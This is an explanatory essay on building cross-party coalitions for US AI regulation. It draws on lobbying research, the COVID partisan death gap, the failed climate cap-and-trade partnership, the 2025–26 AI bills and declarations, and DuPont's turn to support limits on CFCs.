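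A law often leaves the details to a government agency. In the United States, an agency must publish a draft of each rule, accept comments from anyone and explain how it responded to them. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed comments that several organisations had co-signed on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015.

Dwidar explains her method in an interview for Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019). She reasoned that agencies often copy the wording they accept, so she used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that appeared in both a coalition's comment and the final rule. Some phrases could match only because both documents quote the draft rule. She removed the quotations by hand from one year's comments, about 225 of them, and scored them again. The new scores had a correlation of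 about 0.92 with the original ones. The method can detect a change of five words, which may be enough to create a legal protection in a regulation. It would miss cases where an agency adopted a coalition's idea in its own words.

Dwidar looked at two kinds of diversity. An organisationally diverse coalition might include a company such as Sony and a campaign group such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). A bipartisan coalition might include the ACLU, which leans Democratic, and the National Rifle Association, which leans Republican. Organisationally diverse coalitions had significantly more influence on the final rules, but Dwidar found no such advantage for bipartisan ones.

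Dodyk wrongly credits Dwidar with finding that both organisational and partisan diversity predict influence. Dwidar reported a negative result for bipartisan coalitions in the 2019 interview and again in the published article. In a companion article, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, she names organisational diversity and financial capacity among the characteristics that predict influence, but not partisanship.

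The negative result is weaker than it sounds, however. Dwidar says most coalitions in her data were largely nonpartisan, or combined nonpartisan groups with those of one party. Few can have united committed Democrats and Republicans, so her data offer only a limited test of coalitions that do. Officials can also issue a rule without votes from both parties, whereas AI coalitions in Washington usually need those votes to get a bill through the Senate.

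Larger and better-funded coalitions had more influence in Dwidar's published results. This seems to conflict with Lorenz's findings on size, but Dwidar counted organisations that had signed the same text, while Lorenz counted everyone who took the same side. Dwidar also found that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention. That is compatible with Junk's result, because Junk compared diverse coalitions with uniform ones, while Dwidar's finding is about coalitions in general. Still, if Junk's pattern held everywhere, diversity should be a handicap on the many agency rules of this kind. Perhaps officials who draft technical rules have more use than politicians do for information from several kinds of organisation.

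Joining a coalition may not be enough to give groups with little power more influence. In her dissertation, *Power to the partner*, Dwidar analysed comments from over 12,000 organisations and found that lobbying in coalitions significantly increased the influence of mainstream groups, but not that of groups representing minorities. Those groups gained influence when their coalitions had more elite partners. Whether a small charity gains influence by joining an AI campaign might likewise depend on who else has joined.

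### Why unlikely allies count for more

A committee chair has limited time and wants to avoid spending it on bills that will fail later. Lorenz argues that diverse support helps the chair guess which bills can pass. Each legislator depends on particular groups at home, so a bill backed by farmers, hospitals and insurers gives more legislators a reason to vote for it than one backed by hospitals alone. He also draws on the political scientist Robin Phinney, who argues that agreement within a diverse coalition is more credible because such coalitions are harder to hold together.

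Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much difference the identity of a supporter can make. It multiplies the current odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier an endorsement is if the bill is going to pass than if it is going to fail. Suppose a chair gives a bill a 30 per cent chance of passing, which is odds of 3 to 7. The sponsor's usual allies endorse 96 per cent of the bills that pass and 80 per cent of those that fail, a ratio of 1.2. The usual opponents endorse 20 per cent of the bills that pass and 5 per cent of those that fail, a ratio of 4. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that the two groups decide independently.

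| What the chair learns | Likelihood ratio | New chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| The usual allies endorse the bill | 1.2 | 34% |
| The usual opponents endorse it | 4 | 63% |
| Both endorse it | 4.8 | 67% |
| The usual allies decline to endorse it | 0.2 | 8% |
| The opponents endorse it and the allies decline | 0.8 | 26% |

The chair learns little from the allies' endorsement because they would probably have given it anyway. Eight such endorsements would match one from the opponents only if the eight groups had decided separately. Allies tend to follow one another, so it would probably take more than eight. This is one reason a coalition's size alone may do little to impress a committee.

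By the same reasoning, recruiting opponents is risky if it drives away the usual allies. Everyone expects those allies to sign, so their refusal counts heavily against the campaign. In this example, a campaign that wins over its opponents but loses its allies ends up slightly worse off than when it started.

Coalitions can also hide information from policymakers, as they do in Dodyk's mathematical model. Two groups with different aims can each pay for research into whether a policy is any good. Competition pushes them to publish what they find when they lobby separately for rival policies. But if they agree on one policy, they can hide an unfavourable result, and the policymaker cannot tell whether they hid it or never did the research.

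The values Dodyk uses to illustrate the model show how misleading this could be. A policy starts with a 25 per cent chance of being good. One favourable study raises that to 60 per cent, and one unfavourable study lowers it to 10. If the coalition has one of each and shows only the favourable one, the policymaker will put the chance at 60 per cent, when it is 33 per cent given both studies. A policymaker who knew there were two studies and that coalitions hide bad news would put it at about 51 per cent.

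This happens in the model when the groups differ moderately and the policymaker's alternative is weak. If the alternative is strong, the groups need two favourable studies to win, so they pool their research openly. Dodyk's argument is theoretical and offers no data, but it is relevant to AI because companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. An alliance of rivals would deserve more trust if outsiders could see all of its test results.

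### What breadth costs

Broad coalitions are slower to reach agreement, because each new member has to consult its own board or membership before it signs. They may also agree on less. Suppose a campaign starts with ten demands, and each member has an independent 80 per cent chance of accepting each one. If every member has a veto, three members will agree on about five demands and ten members on about one.

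The members could avoid this by softening their demands until nobody objects. In part of Dodyk's model, the further apart the two groups are, the more the group proposing the coalition has to moderate its policy to keep the other group in it. Beyond a certain distance, the groups do not lobby at all.

Softening the demand also makes support from usual opponents a weaker signal that a bill will pass. They concede nothing by agreeing that AI should be safe, so they might endorse 40 per cent of such bills that pass and 30 per cent of those that fail. In the earlier example, their support would then raise the chance of passage from 30 to only 36 per cent, instead of 63. Vague demands are also less useful to agencies, because they contain no clauses that officials could copy. Dwidar notes that effective comments are detailed and technical, and that groups often hire law firms to draft them.

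Free riding is a problem within coalitions as well as between companies or states. A group can lend its name, share in the success and leave the meetings, letters and lobbying to others. In *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, Heaney and Leifeld (2017) found that members tended to contribute more to coalitions that crossed party lines, although one might expect distrust between members to make free riding worse. They interviewed congressional staff and representatives of interest groups and coalitions working on US health policy, and compared how much effort the same groups put into different coalitions.

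Heaney and Leifeld's explanation is that groups see bipartisan support as a sign that a coalition will succeed, and so consider it a better investment. They had also considered that groups might instead hold back for fear of angering party leaders. They studied the most prominent groups in one policy field in 2003. Groups now might fear their party leaders more, and a small charity might behave differently from a national medical association. They also found some evidence that existing ties between members increased contributions, but this depended on how they specified the model.

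Diversity is probably most harmful when a task depends on every member. Heaney and Leifeld draw this point from research on teams, which suggests that in such tasks friction can do more harm than extra perspectives can offset. Keeping a joint negotiating position secret would be one example, because a single member could leak it. Signing a letter to Congress is different, since the letter can still go out if one group withdraws.

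### Whether breadth causes success

These results are observational, so diverse support could be a result of a bill's success rather than a cause. A bill that is clearly going to advance may attract all sorts of supporters who want to be on the winning side or to have a say in the final text. Lorenz controls for the total number of groups lobbying, since earlier research showed that advancing bills attract more of them. He then argues that there is no evidence that the newcomers consistently bring new interests to the supporters' side, and makes the plausible assumption that a bill's net diversity mostly stays constant. A stronger test would use only endorsements made before the committee gave any sign of what it would do.

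A harder problem is that a modest bill that harms nobody will attract diverse support and pass easily even if nobody lobbies the committee. Lorenz treats the stronger results under divided government as evidence for his theory, because that is when a chair most needs help judging which bills can pass. But modest bills also have the greatest advantage under divided government, so the same pattern could appear even if lobbying had no effect. If Lorenz's successful coalitions mostly backed modest bills, an AI campaign that gathered a hundred diverse supporters for a bold bill might gain less than his results suggest.

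Other biases may hide a real benefit. Phinney found that diverse coalitions form more often when an issue is salient, its effects are uncertain and the two sides are closely matched. Some of these fights would be hard for any coalition to win. Lorenz also points out that MapLight chooses bills partly because they have advanced, which tends to make the effects of lobbying look smaller than they are. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that a larger coalition is always better. It is weaker on how much a campaign gains by deliberately recruiting different kinds of ally, and Lorenz's committee results do not show whether the bills became law.

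### A salient issue with quiet details

By December 2026, AI was a highly salient issue, as the scares of September had set company leaders and legislators arguing in public about whether to slow down. On Junk's evidence, a diverse coalition should do better than a uniform one when an issue is this salient. Lorenz's work suggests seeking members with different interests. A tenth AI safety group adds little to a bill that nine others already support, but a hospital association or a farmers' union would add a new interest and might reach legislators whom the others cannot.

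But Junk measured salience issue by issue, and AI policy covers many issues. A proposal to let the government block the release of a model will probably draw lobbyists from every side. The definition of a reportable incident may interest only a few specialists and the companies that must file the reports. On questions like that, her results suggest that a small group that already agrees would do better. A sensible design would therefore use a broad coalition to win the main vote and a smaller group of experts to draft the text and follow it through the agency. Dwidar's findings suggest that even the drafting group should include more than one kind of organisation.

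A coalition would have to decide which demands it will not soften to gain a new ally. Unions that want job protections, companies that want one national standard and safety groups that want the power to stop a release could all sign a general statement. But if a bill set a national standard and left out the power to stop a release, the safety groups might refuse to endorse it, and legislators would notice their absence more than the companies' support.

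## Working across party lines

A US statute on AI usually needs votes from both parties. Any accompanying safety advice will work better if supporters of both parties follow it. Getting both groups to do so becomes much harder once people link a protective measure to one party, as many Americans did with COVID-19 vaccines.

### COVID-19 deaths by party

The first Trump administration funded the rapid development of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, but by the following year Republicans were less willing than Democrats to take them. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, looked for a matching difference in deaths. They linked the deaths of 538,159 people aged 25 or over in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to the states' 2017 voter files. They identified each person's party by registration in Florida and by recent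 primary voting in Ohio. They then used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to predict how many people of each party, county and age group would have died each week without a pandemic. The excess death rate is the percentage by which actual deaths exceeded that prediction.

| Period | Republican voters | Democratic voters | Gap, adjusted for age and state (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points (−2.5 to 0.3) |
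| April to December 2021, after all adults could | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points (6.0 to 9.3) |

In the second period, the Republican excess was about 43 per cent higher than the Democratic one. The gap was widest in counties where few people had been vaccinated and very small where most had been.

The researchers did not know who was vaccinated or the causes of death, and their records cover only about 83.5 per cent of US deaths. The gap in excess death rates between Republicans and Democrats came mainly from Ohio. In Florida, it was not statistically significant over the whole pandemic. Their earlier working paper, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, had put the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 points, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

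Party could also be a proxy for something else, such as income, insurance or existing illness. Elder and O'Brian (2026), in *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, followed Americans born around 1980 and found that conservatives' health worsened during the 2010s. By 2020–22 conservatives were dying at higher rates than liberals, and not only from COVID-19. About half of the growth in the health gap came from people who had changed their politics. But such differences already existed in the first year of the pandemic, when Wallace and colleagues found no gap between the parties. An explanation that doesn't involve vaccines has to include something else that changed in spring 2021, perhaps a new variant that was harder on people in poor health.

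*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability*, a county study, finds an earlier gap. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had up to three times the death rate of Democratic-leaning ones. Both results can be right because Wallace and colleagues compared voters within the same state, which removes most of the effect of a governor's rules, while the county study includes that effect.

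The lesson applies best to operating partnerships. A household or small firm might ignore a warning about AI-assisted fraud because it came from officials of the other party. Elder and O'Brian also found that people on the right trusted their own doctors less, even on matters unrelated to COVID-19, so such distrust may extend well beyond the measure originally in dispute.

### The US Climate Action Partnership

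Ten large companies, including General Electric, DuPont and Duke Energy, formed the US Climate Action Partnership with four environmental organisations in January 2007. They wanted a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. This alliance of polluters and environmentalists would count as strong by the standards of lobbying research. In January 2009 the partnership published a detailed blueprint for a law that would give industry many permits free. The National Wildlife Federation, which had joined after the launch, left because it thought the plan too weak.

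Two Democrats, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, drew on the blueprint for their bill. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, the Republican Lindsey Graham worked on a version with John Kerry and Joseph Lieberman but withdrew in April 2010. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar had already left the partnership. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on a vote because he lacked the support.

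The political scientist Theda Skocpol explained the failure in *Naming the Problem* (2013). The partnership had bargained inside Washington, assuming that big companies would bring moderate Republicans with them. But by then conservative activists and primary voters had turned against climate policy, and Republican legislators had more to fear from them than from chief executives. The partnership had no organised supporters in the states to push back. Skocpol contrasted it with the campaign for health reform, which had built a network of local groups and unions and won in 2010. She recommended paying the money from permits to citizens as a dividend, to give them a reason to defend the law.

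Joseph Romm, a climate blogger and former energy official, replied that Skocpol had blamed President Obama too little, since he had put health reform first and done little for the climate bill. Others blamed the Senate's 60-vote threshold, unemployment of nearly 10 per cent, and Democrats from coal and manufacturing states. Meng and Rode estimated in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019) that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

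Skocpol's comparison with health reform also has a weakness. That law passed without any Republican votes, so it is evidence that organising can hold one party together, but little evidence that it can win over the other. Her explanation of why corporate allies failed is more convincing, and it suggests that a cross-party campaign needs people whose support Republican legislators are afraid to lose. The AI campaigns of 2025 and 2026 had some of these people.

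### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. One clause barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. This was an unusually strong form of preemption because the bill did not replace the state rules with federal ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have opposed it.

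Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, as did 17 Republican governors. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and host of a popular right-wing podcast, campaigned against it alongside child safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, then withdrew her support and moved to delete the clause. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

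The margin exaggerates the agreement and can't be used to count how many senators wanted states to regulate AI, because Cruz himself voted to delete the clause once it was clear that he had lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them voting with all 47 Democrats would have been enough. Those few Republican votes decided the matter, and neither Democrats nor AI safety groups could easily have won them without help from the right. *Beyond Safetyism* (2025), published in American Affairs, a journal sympathetic to the new right, attributes the defeat to social conservatives and advocates of states' rights.

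The idea of preempting state AI laws soon came back. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress.

### From a statement to a declaration

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The first signers included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser, according to the institute's website (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). No legislature adopted the prohibition, but the institute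 repeated the demand almost word for word in a longer text.

The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March and dated it to a meeting in New Orleans in late January. The declaration has 33 principles in five groups. Hardin's press release gives the same number, but the AFP news agency's report in Dawn, *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), gives 34. The principles range from an off-switch for powerful systems to criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

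The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies were among the declaration's first supporters. By 5 December its website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), listed 908 people and 313 organisations. Signing commits them to fairly little, because they agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the union federation, was still cautious and attached its own list of eight labour policies.

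The declaration gave the campaign a name and a list of contacts that it used later in the year, but it did not give legislators a text they could enact. The climate partnership, by contrast, had a detailed plan for a bill but few ordinary supporters.

### Testing, approval and the White House

Two appeals to people in power followed in May. The first was a New York Times article by Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden. In the article, which the Foundation for American Innovation lists as *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026), they describe AI as an immediate risk to national security. They asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

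Independent bodies would carry out the audits under government oversight. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* attacked this as regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, and accused Anthropic of being behind the idea. The charge is partly a guess about motives, but it points to a difficulty for a partnership of former officials, since many of the populists who oppose AI companies do not trust experts from either administration.

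The second was an open letter to Trump from more than 60 of his supporters. Humans First, a conservative group, organised it. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*, the signers included Bannon, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer and about three dozen church leaders. They wanted the government to test the most powerful models and approve each one before release. The letter compared AI with nuclear materials and aviation, where strict controls already apply.

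This was more than the White House would accept. Officials there mostly favoured light regulation, and even those who supported testing had backed away from government approval, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Within days, tech billionaires had persuaded Trump to back off an executive order on AI, according to the headline of Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Loyal supporters had asked a president of their own party for something and had lost to the billionaires, at least for the time being. Skocpol's argument about the power of grassroots conservatives therefore needs qualifying. They can frighten a legislator who faces a primary, but that threat did not apply to Trump, who could not run again.

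In June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts published a draft bill in Congress that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would face audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

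Having one sponsor from each party had therefore brought little support from the left or the safety movement. Obernolte and Trahan tried again in July with the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's provisions for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with stricter duties for larger developers. The bill was also meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

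### September 2026

Left-wing Vermont senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI. He was the first prominent US politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report about a separate draft. Its negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also to override state AI laws.

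The Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington the next day. Sanders and Bannon both spoke in favour of human control of AI. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the programme also included Blackburn, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, the Catholic Archbishop of San Francisco and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, were to speak in person. Garcia told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's safety online.

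NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reported that the organisers wanted Congress to move faster. The day after the assembly, Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Warren is a progressive Democrat, so her support widened the campaign less than a second Republican senator's would have.

Also on 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They set out three minimum requirements for a federal law: the government, rather than companies, should set binding safety standards; independent auditors should examine models; and states should be free to pass stricter laws. The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the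 Institute for Family Studies. The group was narrower than the assembly's, with no unions or churches and few conservatives, but its list of demands was much more usable.

By the end of the month, Congress looked unlikely to do much before the November elections. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), only a fairly toothless measure on AI's electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing.

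### What left and right agree on

The declaration and the Senate letter came from overlapping groups six months apart. Comparing them shows what the coalition kept when it moved from principles to legislation.

| Issue | Pro-Human Declaration, March | Letter to the Senate, September |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Prohibited until there is scientific consensus and public support | No prohibition requested |
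| Oversight of powerful models | Independent review before development, with authority to prohibit | Binding government standards and independent audits |
| Children | Several principles, including testing of chatbots for harm | Named as a further matter for Congress |
| Liability | Companies liable for defects, and executives for some crimes | Not mentioned |
| State laws | Not mentioned | States may go beyond the federal minimum |
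| Work | Broadly shared prosperity, with democratic support for major changes | Not mentioned |
| China | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Agreement across parties is strongest on the demand that humans keep control of AI. Sanders and Bannon could share a platform on it, and Trump allies applied the same idea to the release of models in their letter. It is also the vaguest shared demand, since few people in politics would argue for losing control. It becomes more informative when signers say who should have the power to stop a system, as they do in the Senate letter.

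Child safety has perhaps the most natural support on both sides. The Daily Signal's *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon* describes three camps on the right that oppose rapid AI development: a pro-family camp worried about suicides and fake pornography, a populist camp worried about jobs, and a national security camp worried about Chinese influence. Parents and teachers' unions on the left share much of the pro-family camp's concern. But rules on chatbots for children do little about loss of control, and a legislator could vote for them and feel they had dealt with the AI problem.

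Liability appeals to both sides because it makes companies pay for harm without requiring a new agency to approve their products. The left defends state powers to keep consumer protections, while many conservatives defend them to limit federal power. That overlap was enough to defeat the moratorium, but neither party is united on the issue. Trahan, a Democrat, was willing to accept a temporary override, and several Republican senators wanted national policy to head off state action, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. It is also easier to agree that Congress should leave state laws alone than to agree on what those laws should contain.

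### Where they part

Bannon signed the October statement and the declaration, which call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the May letter, which calls for testing and approval. These positions are compatible, because a government could license today's models and still forbid a more powerful kind. But a bill has to define which systems it forbids. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Depending on how a court read "broad", that might include models already on sale. Supporters of the May letter would let a company release a model that passed its tests, whereas the bill would forbid anyone to develop a superintelligent system, whatever tests it might pass.

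Both populist wings worry about jobs, but they don't share a remedy. In its supplement to the declaration, the AFL-CIO asks for stronger bargaining rights, a voice for workers in AI research and copyright protection. The 33 principles do not mention unions. That omission made it easier for conservatives to sign, and it is probably one reason the federation wrote a supplement. Bloomberg Government's *AI Schism Grips Washington as Tech, Labor Vie for Upper Hand* (2026) reported that in March unions and technology companies held rival events in Washington within days of each other.

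China may be the harder problem. Ball and Buchanan start from competition with authoritarian powers, so they want to deny those powers chips while making American models safer. A pause on American development conflicts with that aim. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that Chinese hackers already use AI tools, that Washington could not offer the guarantees needed for a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons, and that a pause would let other countries get ahead. Supporters of a pause can reply that a model nobody can control endangers the country that builds it. But the Free Beacon's argument is persuasive on cyberattacks, because a government wants good defensive tools whatever its rivals promise. The declaration and the Senate letter both avoid the subject, which kept their signers together but left the main conservative objection unanswered.

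Another weakness is that the letters share some backers. Staff of the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies signed the Trump allies' letter, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, and both institutes also backed the declaration and the Senate letter. A legislator learns less from repeated support by the same few groups than from support by new ones.

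The wider public backlash is more varied. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) found that it included parent groups, religious leaders, environmentalists and former Tea Party activists, whose reasons differed as much as their backgrounds. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubted that these groups would work together and thought the industry was more likely to keep growing. For example, someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use might be satisfied if the company built it in the next county.

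### What has become law

As of December 2026, no federal statute set safety standards for frontier models or gave the government power to block one. Congress had not enacted the Sanders and Casar bill, the FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft or a rival bill that Anthropic had circulated there.

Congress has legislated on narrower matters. The Take It Down Act, which passed in May 2025 with almost no opposition, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours. In December 2026 Trump signed a law, backed by both parties, to speed up permits for energy projects, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). Data centres were part of that debate, and the Senate's version included language on their electricity costs, according to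 a headline listed in More Than Just Parks' bill tracker, *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. The law has little to do with advanced AI risk, and its shorter reviews may help companies build faster.

States have done more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois has also legislated on disclosure. Republican states have passed AI laws too, though mostly on other subjects. Texas, for example, banned AI systems intended to encourage self-harm or crime.

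The case that the coalition made a difference is strongest for the moratorium. Without Republican opponents, the clause would probably have survived in some form, and states would have had strong reasons not to enforce laws like California's. The final count was lopsided, but the outcome was in doubt until the last day, so it is at least plausible that the coalition changed votes, which is more than most campaigns can show. However, the clause's opponents had several motives, and the catastrophic risks of AI were not the main one for governors and musicians.

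The coalition deserves less credit for the state laws. California and New York acted before the declaration existed. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, which later signed the Senate letter, were among the sponsors of the California bill, so members of the coalition helped write and promote it. But Democrats controlled the legislatures in California, New York and Illinois and could pass a bill without Republican votes. The strongest American rules on frontier AI so far have come from states where one party governed alone, and the cross-party alliance mattered mainly in stopping the federal government from overriding them.

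It is harder to credit the coalition for what happened in Congress. The Senate draft, which included a power to block models, appeared in the press on 14 September, a day before the assembly and two days before the coalition's letter, so neither could have prompted it. Earlier campaigning may have helped, as may that summer's AI incidents and whistleblower accounts, which the letter cites as a reason to act. The draft also overrode state laws, contrary to one of the letter's three demands.

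Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard. Trump will still be able to veto it, and in September he wanted AI development to speed up, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a strong bill will need either many Republican votes or a president who has changed his mind. In May, his own supporters could not get him to change it.

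## Whether AI companies should be inside the coalition

A coalition might want AI companies on its side partly because tech billionaires had more success persuading President Trump in May 2026 than his own supporters did. The companies also know most about their own models and would have to carry out any rule about them. But they make their money from the technology the coalition wants to restrain, and as members they could weaken its demands. Governments and campaigners have faced the same choice over ozone-depleting chemicals, tobacco and nuclear power.

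### How DuPont came to support limits on its own product

For decades manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of cheap, non-toxic gases, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it lobbied against regulation, arguing that the science was uncertain.

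*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains why DuPont later changed sides. Its customers moved first, starting in 1975, when Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans. Other firms followed, and the US government then banned most CFCs in sprays. That left American producers with too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont's scientists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but some were toxic, and customers would not pay more for the others while CFCs were legal and cheap. The company stopped funding this research in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules.

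In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had not predicted it and disagreed about its cause, but it frightened the public. Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began calling for an immediate 85 per cent cut in production. By 1986 a DuPont manager and the head of the industry's lobby group both believed strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

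A worldwide limit suited DuPont better than rules that applied only at home. American producers had already lost about 20 per cent of the global market because of the spray-can ban, while European firms went on selling. A treaty would bind those firms too and create a market for substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Refrigerator makers could bear the increase because the gas was a small part of their costs. Even if customers bought half as much at five times the price, revenue would be two and a half times as large.

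In September 1986 DuPont declared its support for a treaty to limit emissions worldwide. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard, and estimated that substitutes could be sold in volume within about five years if governments provided incentives. A year later, as governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a company spokeswoman still saw no need for the treaty's cutbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.

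On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. A scientific panel then reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the period, records that three weeks after the refusal DuPont announced it would stop.

Heckert said afterwards that the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Greenpeace's account, *Du Pont*, emphasises the company's long campaign against effective controls. The timing suggests both accounts are partly right. In 1986 scientists were still arguing about the ozone hole, so the threat of regulation and the prospect of better profits explain the company's first change of position more convincingly than the science does. The panel's findings explain why it went from a limit to a complete phase-out in three weeks. Maxwell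 and Briscoe conclude that the treaty needed all of these causes.

DuPont went on defending its own interests after it changed sides. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. It also told Congress to be sceptical of alternatives to HCFCs, substitutes that damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do. Congress limited HCFCs anyway and taxed the windfall profits on CFCs. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont to develop a replacement for the CFC they used as a solvent. A company that supports a rule can still be a poor judge of how fast its industry could comply.

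### Trade bans and a fund for poorer countries

The 1987 treaty required only a 50 per cent cut in CFC production. Falkner (2005) calls it a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution that later changes turned into an effective one. In London in 1990, the members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

The treaty penalised countries that stayed outside it by restricting their trade with members. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals, with a view to banning their import too, and to consider bans on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving that it met the same limits. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about the main purpose of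 these measures. Some had wanted as many countries as possible to join, while others had mainly wanted to stop factories from moving to countries without limits.

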